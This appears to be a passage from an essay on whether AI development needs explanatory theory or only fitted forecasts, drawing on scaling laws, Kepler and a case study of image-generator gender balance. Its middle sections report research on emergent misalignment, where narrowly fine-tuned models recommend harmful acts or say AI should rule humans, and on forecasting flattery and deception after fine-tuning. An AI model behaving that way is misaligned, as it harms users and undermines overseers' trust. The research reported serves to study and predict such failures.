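Engineers may say that they need reliable forecasts, not explanations. Biderman and colleagues accept that experiments, benchmarks and later repairs have produced remarkable systems, but reply that these methods improve systems locally, so success at one scale gives limited guidance at the next. That reply is weak for loss, since Marin's curve held when extrapolated 300-fold in compute. In the largest direct comparison, Zhou and colleagues' fitted learning rate also did better than one transferred using theory.

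Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, states the complaint more precisely: predictions in deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings, whereas the same law of gravity applies at the Earth's surface and to the Moon's orbit. A company that keeps to one recipe may never leave those related settings, in which case it loses little by having no theory. It loses more when it changes the recipe or cares about a property it has never measured.

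Another objection is that automated research may keep improving AI systems without producing any theory that people can read. Biderman and colleagues answer that such research would speed up work on systems whose failures remain poorly understood. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, strongly advocates automating science but distinguishes it from prediction. He says a predictive model usually works on a problem, a dataset and a measure of success that people chose, and does not necessarily propose explanations or design decisive experiments.

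Adam, an early robot scientist that King describes, did both. It represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. A biologist could read the hypotheses, so automation need not eliminate explanation.

Later systems might be less readable. If one could correctly forecast the effect of any change to a training run, but in a form no person could follow, whether that counted as understanding would depend partly on how we define the word. Simon and colleagues give a practical reply that doesn't depend on the definition, arguing that AI safety will require some human oversight and that a theory people can read gives the overseers somewhere to start. That is a good reason to want such a theory, but it doesn't show that progress would stop without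 one.

The objection from history is that demanding an explanation too early could discourage useful work. Simon and colleagues list many physical laws that people first found as regularities in measurements and only later explained, including those of Kepler, Boyle, Ohm and Planck. Kepler's case shows how much a regularity can contribute. He found that the square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of its distance r from the sun. For a circular orbit, the acceleration towards the sun is

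4π²r/T²

Because T² is proportional to r³, the acceleration is proportional to r/r³, or 1/r². The fitted law therefore implies that gravity weakens with the square of the distance.

A power law in the loss narrows the possibilities much less, because several rival mechanisms produce one. A list of laws that scientists eventually explained also leaves out the regularities that never led to an explanation. In the eighteenth century, astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the sun, measured in multiples of the Earth's, roughly followed 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n for successive whole numbers n, with Mercury at 0.4. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781 at a distance of 19.2, close to the rule's 19.6. Ceres, discovered in 1801, filled a gap that the rule had left at 2.8. But Neptune, discovered later, was at 30.1, where the rule gave 38.8. The rule failed there after passing two tests on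 objects unknown when astronomers proposed it, and nobody had a convincing reason why the distances should follow it.

### A failure with no past runs to fit

An explanation can sometimes make a forecast possible when there are no past cases. Biderman and colleagues give the example of Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long. He reasoned that something must pollinate it and predicted a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

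Nobody made a comparable forecast of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task behaves badly on unrelated requests. Betley and colleagues reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. On selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned. Some recommended harmful acts or said that AI should rule over humans. Fine-tuning did not have this effect in a control experiment where the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

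Owain Evans, one of the study's authors, said that before publication the team showed researchers a list of possible results and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. They rated surprise rather than forecasting probabilities, but their ratings suggest that specialists did not expect the effect.

A fitted curve could not have helped, because no one had measured this property in earlier runs. Even a perfect forecast of the model's loss on code might have given no warning. The example is not a success for explanation either, since no theory of training had predicted the effect.

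Researchers have since found part of a mechanism. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), several studies trace the behaviour to a simple internal object, such as a single direction in the model's representations, and can control it by manipulating that object. But finding such a direction in a model that already misbehaves doesn't let researchers predict which dataset will shift the next model in that direction.

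Knowing whether the training data is harmful is not enough to predict whether the model will be. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports misaligned answers after fine-tuning on a harmless dataset of aesthetic preferences. They made up 5.9% of the coherent answers, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used explicitly misaligned code. The models and data differed, so the difference between the percentages means little. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that such rates depend on which model judges the answers and where the researchers set the threshold, and that two models with the same rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

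Forecasting has become possible to some extent now that many such runs exist. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. A forecaster estimated the probability that a particular dataset would noticeably increase a particular failure in a particular model. The test used the five most capable models, along with datasets that the forecaster had not trained on.

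General-purpose language models did badly when asked directly. On a test set with equal numbers of cases where the failure did and did not increase, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about the same as guessing. Chen and colleagues did better by combining four signals:

- how often the failure had increased in earlier runs
- how coherently the dataset pushed towards that failure
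- how broadly it pushed towards misbehaviour in general
- how often the model already showed the failure before fine-tuning

A language model read the dataset to score the second and third signals, and a simple formula fitted to weaker models' runs combined all four. This forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. Given two cases where the failure increased in only one, it ranked that case higher 80% of the time, compared with 65% for the best language model asked directly.

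The formula relied almost entirely on the signal for breadth, which Chen and colleagues had included because earlier work attributed emergent misalignment to a broadly misaligned persona. They therefore used a partial explanation to choose what to measure and past runs to decide how much weight to give it. The result still would not have helped in 2025, because there were no earlier runs from which to calculate how often the failure increased, and nobody had listed it as a failure to check. The multiple-choice questions are also an imperfect substitute for conversation. Removing the examples that the signals flagged often improved the multiple-choice results, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

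Once developers know what to look for, they can often intervene without a forecast. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. This is evidence against the view that intervening is harder than predicting, because a developer only has to test checkpoints and stop when results get worse.

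### Choosing data to produce a stated result

Design is harder to achieve by monitoring. Biderman and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants the share of women in an image generator's pictures of a profession to match the share reported by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The developer must decide what share of the training images for that profession should show women. Using the Bureau's figure does not work, and Biderman and colleagues say that no current training method gives the desired result.

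Models can exaggerate imbalances in their data. According to work that Biderman and colleagues cite, image classifiers do this mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than the category the classifier is meant to learn. Nobody has established whether the same is true of image generators, where several stages of training could each strengthen or weaken the imbalance.

A developer could try to fit a curve. Suppose that women make up 30% of a profession, but a generator trained on images with that share produces women only 20% of the time. A second generator, trained on images that are 50% women, produces them 50% of the time. On a straight line through these two points, each additional percentage point in the data adds 1.5 points to the output, so an output of 30% would require a training share of about 36.7%.

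That might solve the problem for one profession and one model. The two points could lie elsewhere for another profession, a larger model or a different style of caption. After each change, the developer would need to do more training runs, or at least check that the old line still held. An explanation of what determines the 1.5 would let the developer calculate the share from measurements of the images and captions.

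Developers can also change the prompt instead of the model. When DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI added words such as "Black" or "female" to some users' prompts without telling them. A rule that adds such words at random can control how often women appear for a listed job title, but the association stays in the model. The rule would also miss a prompt that describes the job without naming it, such as "a person chairing a board meeting".

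Researchers could directly test a claim to understand the imbalance. They would develop their account using some professions, then predict the training share needed for a profession they had left out. They would train a generator on that share and count the women in the images it produces, both from prompts that name the job and from prompts that only describe it.
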